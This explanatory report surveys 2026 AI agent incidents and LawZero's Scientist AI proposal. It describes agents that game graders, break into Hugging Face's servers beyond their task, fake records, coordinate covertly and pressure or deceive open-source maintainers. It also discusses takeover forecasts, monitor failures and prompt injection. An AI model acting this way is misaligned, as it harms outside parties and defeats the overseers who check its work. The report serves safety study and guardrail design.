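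The researchers conveyed the grader's preferences through training documents rather than instructions, because models sometimes recognise a preference stated in the instructions as a test and choose the answer they think the testers want. Training on documents partly avoids this. The team also tried trivial preferences, such as which kind of quotation marks to use in code. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

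None of these versions had received safety training, and OpenAI did not release them. The study is evidence about what reinforcement learning does by itself, and it does not show how much of the effect would remain in a finished product. It does fill a gap in the theory by showing a model acting on its beliefs about reward, and doing so more as training went on. The 9% figure is somewhat reassuring, because the late version kept its promises when it believed the grader wanted honesty. Such a model becomes a problem when the grader is wrong or when the model believes nobody is grading.

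Training a model to cheat seems to strengthen its tendency to follow the grader's preference. Højmark and colleagues also examined a version of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, that others had trained to cheat on programming tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

### The attack on Hugging Face

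ExploitGym is a cybersecurity test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. In the second week of July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on it, each on its own isolated computer without internet access. Many could not succeed, because the specified flaw doesn't offer a way in for an estimated 30 to 40% of the programs.

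Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to leave each other messages through a shared internal service. Over about five days, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of those involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

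Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They did not use this method because they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that the scorer would check the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. To deceive the scorer, some tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, and others tried to falsify their own records or interfere with the scoring. They hoped that files on Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked, and they broke into the company's servers on 11 July after one agent found login details left exposed on the internet.

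OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent found its flag, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting what they had on the first night.

The investigators used an AI model to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in information about the scorer or access to it, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) instead describes looking up solutions online as a primary driver. The accounts differ mostly in emphasis, since both describe agents trying to cheat on a test, but the investigators' version explains why agents that already had the answers kept going.

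The agents were often willing to help each other even when it put them at a disadvantage. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others volunteered for experiments that could crash their runs. A coordinating agent told a volunteer to go ahead if it accepted "permadeath", and it did. Many volunteers thought they had little to lose because they believed that just seeing the flag had disqualified them.

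Their reasoning also shows that they knew the attack was outside their task. One agent noted this and added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until a second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a real researcher from a hijacked account. The investigators had an AI model search all the records for agents that considered alerting a person. It found between three and six, none of which did so.

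Agents faked entries in about 7% of the records, apparently as small tests of the method. They wrote about fooling the automated scorer and only rarely about hiding from people, but the faked entries would still have misled a person reading the record.

### How much harm, and how close to a takeover?

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports that the attackers reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with the public models it hosts, and was still checking whether the attackers had reached customers' data. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained attack commands, so the staff switched to an openly available model on their own computers.

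According to OpenAI, some agents also copied private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

The counts of agents and messages come from stored logs, so they are much more reliable than the account of motives. The records were too long for the three investigators to read, so they gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had joined the attack. The model made errors that the investigators took some time to catch, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also had no access to the research model that drove the attack. Their agreement with OpenAI covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

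Cotra drew a much bolder conclusion in a personal essay than in the findings she co-wrote. She wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. It could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring while the company handed over more and more of its work.

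The joint investigation contains no such estimate and did not set out to examine whether agents would do worse things in other circumstances. Nobody can check the 50% figure, because there is no agreed way to measure the distance to a takeover. The scale of the cooperation supports Cotra's concern. But the agents made little effort to fool people, as she acknowledges, and a hidden operation would depend on deceiving them.

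### Real people and organisations

Two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident while testing seven models in hacking exercises on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

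In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. AISI adds that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on somebody being careful.

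AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the exercise appear impossible to solve within its limits. But in other runs, the agent had everything it needed for a proper solution and still targeted outsiders.

Anthropic has reported four incidents of its own, all in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had given it internet access. As in AISI's exercises, the models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic later had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and found no other cases as severe. An agent that believes it is in a simulation may do real damage without meaning to, so these incidents are weaker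 evidence of its aims than the Hugging Face attack.

At least one agent has acted against a real person outside a test. Lynch and colleagues describe how a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a popular program for drawing charts, rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. The case clearly resembles the blackmail experiment, though here the agent had plenty of other options.

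### Five explanations

People who have studied these cases explain them in different ways, and each explanation leads one to expect something different.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Hidden goals | Agents deceive the people in charge of them, even when no task or score gives them a reason to |
| Over-eager pursuit of a score | Behaviour follows what the agent believes about its grader, and gets worse with more reinforcement learning |
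| Imitation of stories | Behaviour depends on how a scene is written, and changes when the model learns from different stories |
| Poor containment | Better barriers and monitoring would have prevented the damage |
| Tests that invite misconduct | The behaviour disappears in ordinary work, or when the agent has a permitted way to succeed |

Imitation is the best-supported explanation for the results of the blackmail experiments. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in fiction, because its safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. The researchers also trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about AIs that behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from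 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

That explanation works less well for Hugging Face, even though the agents called themselves a "swarm" and a "collective", which sounds like science fiction. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that unauthorised messages between agents and attempts to probe the surrounding systems both became more common as the run went on. A model learns its stories in pretraining, before reinforcement learning starts, so imitation alone would not produce this rise.

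If the agents were pursuing a score, a rise would indeed be expected, and that explanation also fits much else about the attack. According to OpenAI's records, its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents also spent days trying to satisfy a check that they wrongly believed the scorer made, much as the late version of o3 acted on what it had learned from the invented documents.

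Bengio argues that reward-seeking agents will cooperate whenever their goals overlap. That explains the joint effort to fool the scorer, but not the agents that risked their own task to help others. Some of them believed they had already lost, and one that still had a chance withdrew its experiment minutes before submitting because the risk to its own task was too high. Others wrote that helping would be altruistic. OpenAI thinks the habit came from training in which agents work in teams, which is plausible, but no one outside the company has tested it.

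The agents showed little sign of hidden goals. An agent with secret plans would want above all to conceal them from people, but the agents at OpenAI made almost no attempt to disguise the reasoning in which they set out their plans. Mythos 5's case is more worrying in one respect, because it did deceive people. The Record reports that the smaller model that summarises Mythos 5's reasoning once refused to continue because it would not assist with plans involving social engineering. AISI took this as support for the view that the main model's reasoning was deceptive. However, the deception served the task AISI had set. Gemini's sabotage comes closest to a goal of the agent's own, but the researchers had written the agent's objections into its files. These observations count against hidden goals but do not rule them out, since an agent that hid its aims well would leave no evidence.

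Poor containment explains how the damage happened, but not why the agents acted as they did. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warnings. Agents had been leaving each other notes since 12 May, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this later that month. On 5 July engineers began dealing with an outage that the agents had caused. Their repairs wiped the messages, but the people leading the response did not know that agents were using the service to communicate. OpenAI also had software to monitor agents' reasoning, but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

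The developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that AISI's agents attacked real targets, given that they had open internet access and their filters were disabled. OpenAI's figures partly support him. When the company repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some conditions. OpenAI has an interest in that result, but an effect this large is probably real, so test conditions evidently matter a great deal.

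They are only part of the explanation, because AISI's agents also misbehaved when a proper solution was available. AISI could not rule out that Mythos 5 took the people it deceived for characters in an exercise. Its analysis of what the agent believed had given mixed results and was still going on when AISI published its report. AISI also could not say how likely such behaviour is outside tests, because it had seen only a few events under very specific conditions.

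Over-eager pursuit of a task or score is therefore the best single explanation of the incidents in July 2026, and the test conditions made it worse. This is less sinister than a secret plan, but the agents still aren't safe. People routinely give agents difficult and sometimes impossible jobs, and an agent that treats every obstacle as part of the problem to be solved will eventually treat a person that way.

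### What limited the damage

The attack on Hugging Face lost momentum partly by accident, when a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended their runs, and don't know whether the agents would otherwise have reached their aim. Ethical concerns played a smaller part. They led one agent to avoid restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, but it kept using login details it had no right to use.

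OpenAI now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning whenever it trains or tests models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools. After the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. These rules cover only OpenAI's own work, and the company expects other developers' models, including openly available ones, to reach similar abilities soon.

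## How would an AI that predicts but does not act work?

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied on an AI model to read most of the records, and it might have misled them. Bengio wants to build a system that people could trust with such a job because it would have no stake in the answer. His Scientist AI would estimate how likely a statement is to be true, including statements about what an agent's next action would cause. It would leave acting to people or other software.

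Bengio and colleagues proposed three uses for such an AI in their 2025 paper. Scientists could use it to look for explanations and plan experiments. It could serve as a guardrail, a separate check that can block an agent's proposed action. Researchers could also use it to work out how to build smarter systems safely, a job that Bengio's group considers particularly dangerous to give to agents. The 2025 paper contains no equations. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues published the mathematics in July 2026, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Many of these researchers work at LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal to build the system.

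### From a statement to a probability

One part of a Scientist AI, which the 2026 paper calls the Explainer, proposes possible explanations. Another, the Predictor, takes a statement and any background the user wants it to assume, and returns the probability that the statement is true. In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the example statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the answer is 0.05.

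A language model also calculates probabilities, but only of which words come next. After "The capital of Australia is", the probability it gives to "Sydney" partly reflects how often people make that mistake. The Predictor would instead estimate the probability that Sydney is the capital.

The Predictor can answer easy questions in one step. On harder ones it works with the Explainer:

1. The Explainer proposes a few statements that bear on the question. If someone asks whether a mathematical conjecture is true, it might propose a sketch of a proof.
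2. The Predictor estimates how likely each of these statements is to be true.
3. It estimates the answer to the original question on the assumption that they are true, or that some of them are false.
4. The program repeats this with other sets of statements and averages the results.

A user can read the proposed statements and question each one. The Predictor keeps no memory between questions, which would make it harder for a faulty one to carry out a plan over many answers.

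### Averaging over theories

The Predictor's target comes from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. Each theory about how the world works starts with a probability, which is higher for theories with shorter descriptions. The data then raise the probability of theories that fit them well and lower the rest. An ideal Predictor would answer a question by averaging the theories' answers, weighting each answer by its theory's probability.

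Suppose that a coding agent wants to delete some stored data, as the agent at PocketOS did. The evidence makes it 90% likely that the storage holds only test data, in which case deleting it has a 0.1% chance of doing serious harm. But there is a 10% chance that the live database depends on it, and then the chance of harm is 50%. The average is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0509

or about 5.1%. A system that settled on the likelier theory and ignored the other would report 0.1%, about one-fiftieth as much. Nearly all of the 5.1% comes from the theory that is probably wrong. Even if further evidence made the test-data theory 99% likely, the average would still be about 0.6%, six times the figure for that theory alone.

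The average also shows when more information would help. Checking which programs use the storage would move the estimated risk close to either 0.1% or 50%. Bengio and colleagues think the same method could plan scientific experiments without an agent. The Predictor would estimate the result of each possible experiment under each theory, and scientists would run the one whose predicted results differ most between theories.

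### How strict a guardrail has to be

A guardrail needs a limit on how much risk it allows, and a limit that seems cautious for one action can be dangerously high over thousands. If each action independently has a probability p of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm in n actions is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Risk per action | 100 actions | 10,000 actions | 1,000,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) | 1% | 63% | Almost certain |
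| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% |

Ten thousand actions is not many. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and each took many steps. But the table's figures hold only if every action carries the full permitted risk and the risks are independent. Most real actions would carry far less risk. And if the whole risk came from one shared uncertainty, such as whether a backup system works at all, 10,000 actions could be little more dangerous than one.

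Checking that the Predictor can respect a limit of one in a million is much harder than setting that limit. Testers would need to watch about three million approved actions without seeing any harm before they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in a million. Nobody could run such a test for a catastrophe, so confidence would have to come from the design.

The 2026 paper sets the limit differently, by comparing the odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it doesn't. Its guardrail withholds any answer that would multiply the odds of harm by more than a chosen factor. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would. The guardrail then estimates a 30% chance that telling the user this would lead to a harm on the designers' list.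 That is far too high, so the user gets a symbol that means "no prediction".

A user might still learn something from a refusal. If the system gives a number for recipes that fail but refuses to answer for those that work, a refusal suggests that the recipe works. Designers could avoid this by making the system refuse all questions of that kind.

Comparing odds also permits large increases in risk when harm is already likely. A guardrail that blocks any answer that more than doubles the odds of harm would stop one that raised the risk from one in a billion to three in a billion, but allow one that raised it from 50% to 60%, because the odds rise only from 1 to 1.5. Designers would need to set a much lower multiple where the background risk is high. They would also need a limit on the total risk from all answers, since Bengio and colleagues accept that many answers that each pass the check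 can together do serious damage.

Doing nothing is not always safe, either. If an agent is halfway through restarting a power station, blocking its next action could be the most dangerous choice. The paper assumes that doing nothing is the cautious option and leaves other cases for separate analysis.

### Separating facts from claims

A language model may pick up goals from the people whose writing it imitates. To prevent this, LawZero would rewrite the training data before the Predictor learns from it, a process LawZero calls contextualisation. It would present direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems as facts, and almost everything else as a record that a certain person or organisation said something at a certain time.

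The 2026 paper gives the example of a page on which the Flat Earth Society states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The Predictor takes it as fact that the society published this claim, but treats the claim itself as a separate statement whose probability it has to estimate from all the other evidence. Greetings and expressions of taste, such as "Red is the best colour", are also recorded as things that somebody said.

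Training then has to connect the claims to the world, so whenever a record shows someone making a claim, the Explainer must include the claim being true among the possible explanations. If a hundred websites state that a herbal tea cures colds, the tea may work, or the websites may be selling it. A clinical trial in the data would help to decide between these explanations. Training a model only to continue the websites' text does much less to make it distinguish between them.

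Outside mathematics and science, nearly all text consists of claims, so the Predictor's training data would contain few certified facts about politics, history or people's intentions. It might then learn to treat "this is true" as meaning "people would say this". Bengio and colleagues reply that a fact is usually the simplest explanation, because it can account for what many people wrote in different languages and periods. This argument is convincing for a well-documented event, but less so for a mistake that nearly everyone shares. The paper lists the point as an assumption that needs testing, and does not guarantee that the Predictor would arrive at moral truths.

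The paper also specifies what a program that sorts facts from claims must achieve, but does not provide one. Such a program would have to process a large part of everything people have written and, according to the paper, would probably make occasional errors. LawZero also would not build the finished Predictor on an existing language model, so it could not reuse the expensive pretraining that other companies have already done.

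Contextualisation should also help against prompt injection, in which attackers hide commands in text. The Predictor would treat "ignore all previous instructions" as evidence that somebody wrote those words, and it is not trained to follow instructions. An attacker could still plant false evidence, such as by publishing many pages that say a dangerous program is harmless. Bengio and colleagues expect only partial protection, and their guarantee does not cover attacks.

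### Keeping consequences out of training

An accurate forecaster can still be dangerous if it has a way to make its forecasts come true. LawZero gives the example of a footballer on Brazil's World Cup team who predicts that Brazil will lose and then plays badly on purpose. Training that rewarded him for correct forecasts would also reward him for playing badly.

The 2026 design therefore requires "consequence invariance". The training process may score the Predictor only on how well it explains a fixed set of past data. It may not reward the Predictor for what happens after people read an answer, such as a user being pleased or a forecast turning out right. Developers also may not choose between versions of the Predictor by comparing their results in use, because that would favour a version that had steered events. They can record what happened and add it as ordinary evidence to the data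 for a later Predictor.

The Predictor can still learn about consequences. It could learn from past cases to estimate what would follow if a central bank raised interest rates, or if the Predictor itself published a certain forecast. No part of its training would favour one outcome over another. LawZero admits that the Predictor would also be indifferent to morality, even though it could estimate whether an action breaks a moral rule.

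The paper also states the condition formally. If nothing in the past distinguishes two possible futures, such as a fair coin landing heads or tails tomorrow, swapping their labels should not change how training proceeds. A training process with a hidden reward for heads would fail this test.

One of the paper's examples shows that the formal condition is weaker than it sounds. A marker moves left or right along a line, and published forecasts influence which way it goes. A Predictor that treats left and right alike cannot steer the marker to +5 from both sides, because that would favour the right. But it could steer the marker to zero, which is its own mirror image. Real harms may often lack a separate mirror image too. A future in which people keep control of AI is not interchangeable with one in which they lose it, so the swap test may not help much with the outcome that worries Bengio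 most. The simpler rule against rewarding consequences still applies in that case.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

An AI's predictions can still influence events even if the AI isn't rewarded for influencing them. Suppose a bank is in trouble. If the published chance of failure is below 50%, customers stay calm and the real chance is 5%. If the published chance is 50% or more, they withdraw their money and the real chance is 90%. A forecast of either 5% or 90% would therefore be accurate, but only once it was published.

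Bengio and colleagues treat publishing a forecast as an action with effects of its own. The system looks for a number q that satisfies

q = probability of the event, if the system publishes q

When several forecasts would be accurate once published, as with the bank, the surrounding software chooses among them by written rules that people can inspect, such as a preference for the safer outcome. Sometimes every forecast would be wrong once published. For example, a forecast of 50% or more might lead the government to rescue the bank, cutting the chance of failure to 10%, while a lower forecast would leave the chance at 80%. The software would then choose the forecast with the smallest error, just under 50%, which would still be about 30 points too low.

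Publishing a forecast of 5% instead of 90% might save the bank, so whoever writes the rules is making a decision with large effects. The design moves that decision out of the neural network, where nobody can read it, and into ordinary code. The 2025 paper also suggests asking what would happen if the AI did not exist or had no influence. That question usually has a single answer, but the answer may be wrong about the real world as soon as people see it.

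### Could a predictor develop aims of its own?

Training might produce a goal that nobody rewarded, as it did in the coin game. A Predictor might learn to seek influence while giving accurate answers in training. It could then understate some dangers and let harmful actions past the guardrail.

The main theorem in the 2026 paper addresses this possibility. It calls a Predictor dangerous if using it, even behind its own guardrail, would raise the odds of a chosen harm by more than a set amount. At every stage of training, it puts a ceiling on the chance of ending up with one:

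chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

The theorem groups untrained networks, whose parameters are still random, by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the chance that the trained network is dangerous is at most one in a million. If C were a billion, the theorem would not limit that chance.

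Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. They imagine a Predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. The Predictor might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 healthy users, or 10,000 replies in all, always in the dangerous direction, to let the chatbot gravely harm them. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 1 in 10^20,000.

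The paper makes clear that this number is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But neural networks often make many errors for a single reason. A Predictor that had wrongly learned that conversation never harms anyone would misjudge all 10,000 replies. If 1% of Predictors had made this error, the chance of misjudging them all would be 1%, even if none had a hidden goal. The paper acknowledges that dangerous errors would be much less rare if they lay along directions in which networks commonly vary.

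The argument for a small C is that training does not reward the consequences of answers, so it would favour dangerous networks only by accident. I think this is the most important idea in the paper and also the least certain, because training routinely finds extremely rare networks. For example, it finds networks that can produce French, which a random network almost never can. But French helps a network predict its data, whereas understating danger makes the Predictor's answers worse, which the training objective penalises directly. Some habit that improves accuracy could still happen to bring dangerous errors with it.

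Nobody can calculate C or R for a real system. Researchers could train many Predictors from different random starts and search for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, but finding none would not prove it.

A network may also hold knowledge that it never states, and researchers call the problem of extracting it "eliciting latent knowledge". The Explainer helps because its stated reasons have to contribute to the answer, and the Predictor checks each of them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this solves only part of the problem. They argue that a hidden aim would still have to produce a pattern of wrong answers before it could do damage, so their argument again depends on how rare such patterns are.

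The guarantee has further conditions:

- **The data contain enough evidence of the danger.** Even a perfectly honest Predictor can't warn of a hazard that the evidence does not reveal.
- **Nobody has rigged the data or the starting probabilities.** Someone who controlled them could make honest reasoning lead to harmful answers.
- **The guardrail is adequate over the whole period of use.** The paper assumes this for an ideal Predictor and does not derive it from the limit on single answers.
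- **People have described the harm well enough.** The paper notes that a description which could withstand determined attempts to get around it would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

The theorem covers only hidden aims in a single Predictor. It does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, several Predictors working together or agents built around one. The accident at PocketOS was a factual mistake, so a guardrail that made the same mistake could meet every condition of the theorem and still approve the deletion. LawZero's public announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), states that the result rests on assumptions and is "not an absolute guarantee". It also states that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That is true of lying, which makes a Predictor less accurate, but an accurate Predictor would also be more useful to someone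 who wanted to misuse it.

### What happens with limited computing power?

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues argued that more computing power would make a Scientist AI safer, while it tends to make agents more dangerous. They reasoned that a Scientist AI's training problem has exactly one best solution, the ideal Bayesian answer, and that more computing power brings the system closer to it. The 2026 paper proves several results of this kind about what happens as computing power, and in some cases data, grows without limit. It does not calculate how large a real system's errors would be.

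Averaging over theories is a likely source of error, because no computer can consider every theory and the system relies on the few that the Explainer proposes. In the deleted-data example, the estimate falls from 5.1% to 0.1% if the Explainer never proposes that the live database might depend on the storage. If it picked theories at random according to their probability, 20 picks would miss a 10% theory about 12% of the time and a 1% theory about 82%. A well-trained Explainer would do better, since its job is to find the theories that matter to the question, but rare and disastrous possibilities would be the easiest to miss.

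The paper's remedy is a safety margin. If the Predictor's estimates could be off by up to 0.1 percentage points, a guardrail with a limit of 5% should block anything above 4.9%. This fails for a limit of one in a million. Even an action with an estimated risk of zero could have a true risk of 0.1%, a thousand times the limit, so the guardrail would have to block everything. For such a strict guardrail to be useful, the Predictor would need far smaller errors on safe actions than on uncertain ones.

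The proofs also show that overconfident answers become rare among the questions people typically ask. That would be enough for weather forecasts, but an agent looking for a way past a guardrail does not ask typical questions. The more plans it tries, the more likely it is to find one that the Predictor wrongly rates as safe. Developers could limit how often an agent may try, or stop it after the guardrail has rejected several of its plans. Limiting each agent separately might not be enough, because agents can share what they learn, as those in the Hugging Face attack did.

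### What LawZero has published and built

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 at Mila, the Quebec AI institute he also founded. The Logic, a Canadian news site, reported that donors initially gave LawZero US$30 million. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* puts the sum at $40 million, probably the same amount in Canadian dollars. A Gates Foundation grant then raised the total to $35 million, according to The Quantum Record's *‘Godfather of AI’ Proposes New Type of Neural Network*.

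On 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany announced much more money for LawZero in a joint funding commitment. The headline figure of C$300 million is a maximum, according to LawZero (2026). *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) reported that the funding would pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing facilities in Canada, through a partnership with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C. LawZero had announced in July that Nvidia, the AI chip maker, was donating computing resources to train and evaluate core components of the system.

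Most of what LawZero has published about Scientist AI is theory, and in late November 2026 its *Research* page listed no test of a trained Scientist AI. The page did list an experiment on existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. Researchers disturbed each model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence that was, and the models often answered perfectly. One kind of disturbance resembled a technique that developers use only in training, so a model might be able to tell whether it is being trained. That would matter for any system whose safety depends on how it behaved in training, but the experiment doesn't show whether Scientist AI works.

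The 2026 paper proposes tests that could begin before the system is finished. Researchers could ask about the same claim once as a fact and once as something a person said, and see whether the answers differ where they should. They could also reword or translate a question and check that the probability stays the same. The finished Predictor would not start from a language model, but researchers could retrain an existing language model on sorted data and compare its honesty and reasoning with the original's.

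LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant. Initially, they would monitor agents such as those built on Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and block actions that are too likely to cause harm.

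## Would AI without agency stay that way, and would anyone choose it?

Someone could turn LawZero's predictor into an agent with little effort, and most customers might prefer an agent. Researchers debated both problems between 2012 and 2019 in discussions of "tool AI", which informs or advises people and leaves the acting to them. By April 2026 Bengio had largely accepted both points and was designing an agent himself.

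### Google Maps as a model for safe AI

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then co-ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, a small research group in California. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky expected advanced AI to be a powerful agent and wanted to work out how to give it goals compatible with human ones. Karnofsky thought a superhuman AI could work like Google Maps instead. Google Maps scores the possible routes and displays the best one. It has no goal that tricking the driver would serve, and a driver who dislikes the route can ask for another.

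The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen quotes Karnofsky's proposal at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Karnofsky wrote that a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity. A tool then explains the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. He pointed out that programmers can build nearly all existing software either way, and he expected the same of human-level AI.

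Yudkowsky replied the next month that drivers can judge a route because they know what they want from it. A superhuman plan to cure a disease could have far more consequences than anyone could read through, so the AI would have to choose which ones to mention. To choose well, it would need to know what people care about, which was the problem Karnofsky hoped to avoid. A discussion thread under Karnofsky's post, *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, gives the example of an AI that is asked to eliminate a patient's disease and writes a report so terrifying that the patient dies, which counts as a success. A defender of tools answered that a proper tool would work out its answer separately from how to present it, so it would not favour answers for their effect on the reader, but admitted that the more precisely one defined a tool, the less certain it became that most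 powerful AI would be one.

ChatGPT partly supported both sides. At first it was a tool in Karnofsky's sense, since people decided what to do with its replies, and it became very popular. But OpenAI had trained it partly on human approval, which rewarded it for its effect on readers, and leaving people to do the acting does not remove that incentive.

### What the slow human step costs

Gwern, who began the essay in 2016, expects buyers to prefer agents because they want results rather than advice. Someone who uses Google Maps wants to be at the destination, preferably without driving. Keeping a person in the process also slows it down, which Gwern explains with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. Speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If a person takes up half the time needed for each trading decision, no improvement to the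 trading program can make the whole process more than twice as fast.

Suppose a machine works on a job for 50 minutes and a person spends another 10 minutes approving its commands. Reviewing only the plan would take the person 2 minutes.

| Speed of the machine | Person approves every command | Person approves the plan | No approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 60 minutes | 52 minutes | 50 minutes |
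| 10 times as fast | 15 minutes | 7 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 100 times as fast | 10.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 0.5 minutes |

At the machine's present speed, dropping all approval saves 17% of the time. If the machine were 100 times as fast, it would save 95%, even though the approval work is the same at both speeds. Approving only the plan is a good compromise for a while, but at the highest speed even a two-minute review makes the job take five times as long as it would with no approval.

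Involving a person may also make the result worse. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, players were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click. People now mainly prepare the openings.

Coding agents have followed a similar course since ChatGPT. Users of Claude Code approved almost everything, testers missed most of the dangerous commands, and Anthropic made an automated check the default. Bengio and colleagues accept that competition favours more agentic systems. They cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth on the order of 10 quadrillion US dollars, and think that only global coordination could restrain a race to build it.

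The argument is weakest where the harm from a mistake would far outweigh the time saved. It is worth losing ten minutes to avoid deleting a live database. But the person who saves the time does not always bear the harm, and a fast system can do a lot of damage before anyone steps in. The trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012, and Gwern finds this unsurprising, since no firm could keep many people involved in such a fast process. Gwern allows that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the spread of agents, but expects the pressure to use them to remain.

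### Does acting make a system more intelligent?

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, which would matter even if nobody minded waiting. An agent can always refrain from acting, so it should do at least as well as a tool if it has enough data to learn when not to act. A system that chooses its own data, experiments and computations can also learn much faster.

Suppose a chemist wants to find the concentration at which a substance becomes toxic, to within a thousandth of the possible range. If she tests concentrations at random, she will need roughly a thousand tests. If she starts in the middle and halves the remaining range each time, she will need only ten, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Gwern cites results of this kind from "active learning", in which an algorithm picks the examples it learns from.

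AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, is a more famous case. It first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, which made it about as strong as a professional. It then played against itself, reached positions absent from the human records, and became superhuman. Gwern adds that experts rarely make the stupidest mistakes, so a model that learns only from their records may learn nothing about what to do after one.

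Many of Gwern's examples involve very little agency in Bengio's sense. They include networks that choose which part of an image to examine and programs that choose the settings for training another network. Such a program needs no affordances outside its computer, which is why Bengio and colleagues are willing to allow reinforcement learning for tuning settings. Choosing experiments doesn't require an agent either. In the chemist's case, a predictor would be least certain about the middle of the remaining range, and an ordinary program could use the predictor's answers to pick that test. The chemist would still need only ten tests, but she would again be the slow step because she would have to run them herself.

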